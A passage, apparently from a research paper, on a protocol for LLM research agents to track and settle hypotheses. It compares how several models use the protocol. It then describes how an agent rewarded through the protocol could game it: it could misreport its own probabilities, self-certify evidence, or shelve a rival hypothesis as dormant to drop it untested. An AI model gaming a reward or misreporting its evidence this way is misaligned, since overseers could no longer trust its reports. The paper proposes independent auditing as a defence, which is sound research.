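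Agents may not keep such a record unless a designer requires it. A comparison agent with the same language model but only a planning tool spent 83% of its steps on tests and never stated a change in its beliefs. Weaker models also used the protocol less well. GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% unsettled. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and attached no evidence to any of them.

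The protocol guides the agent's research and isn't a training reward, so a designer would have to make at least two changes to use it as one. The agent currently states its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, which would let it keep S under consideration or dismiss L. A program should calculate the weights instead, and someone else should check the evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest an independent auditor to check the evidence, who could work directly from the existing record.

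The protocol also lets the agent shelve a hypothesis as "dormant", and automatically shelves an unsettled hypothesis when the agent merges it into a broader one. This is sensible in ordinary research, but under a discrimination reward it would let the agent remove L from the list without testing it. A shelved rival should therefore keep its weight until the evidence lowers it.
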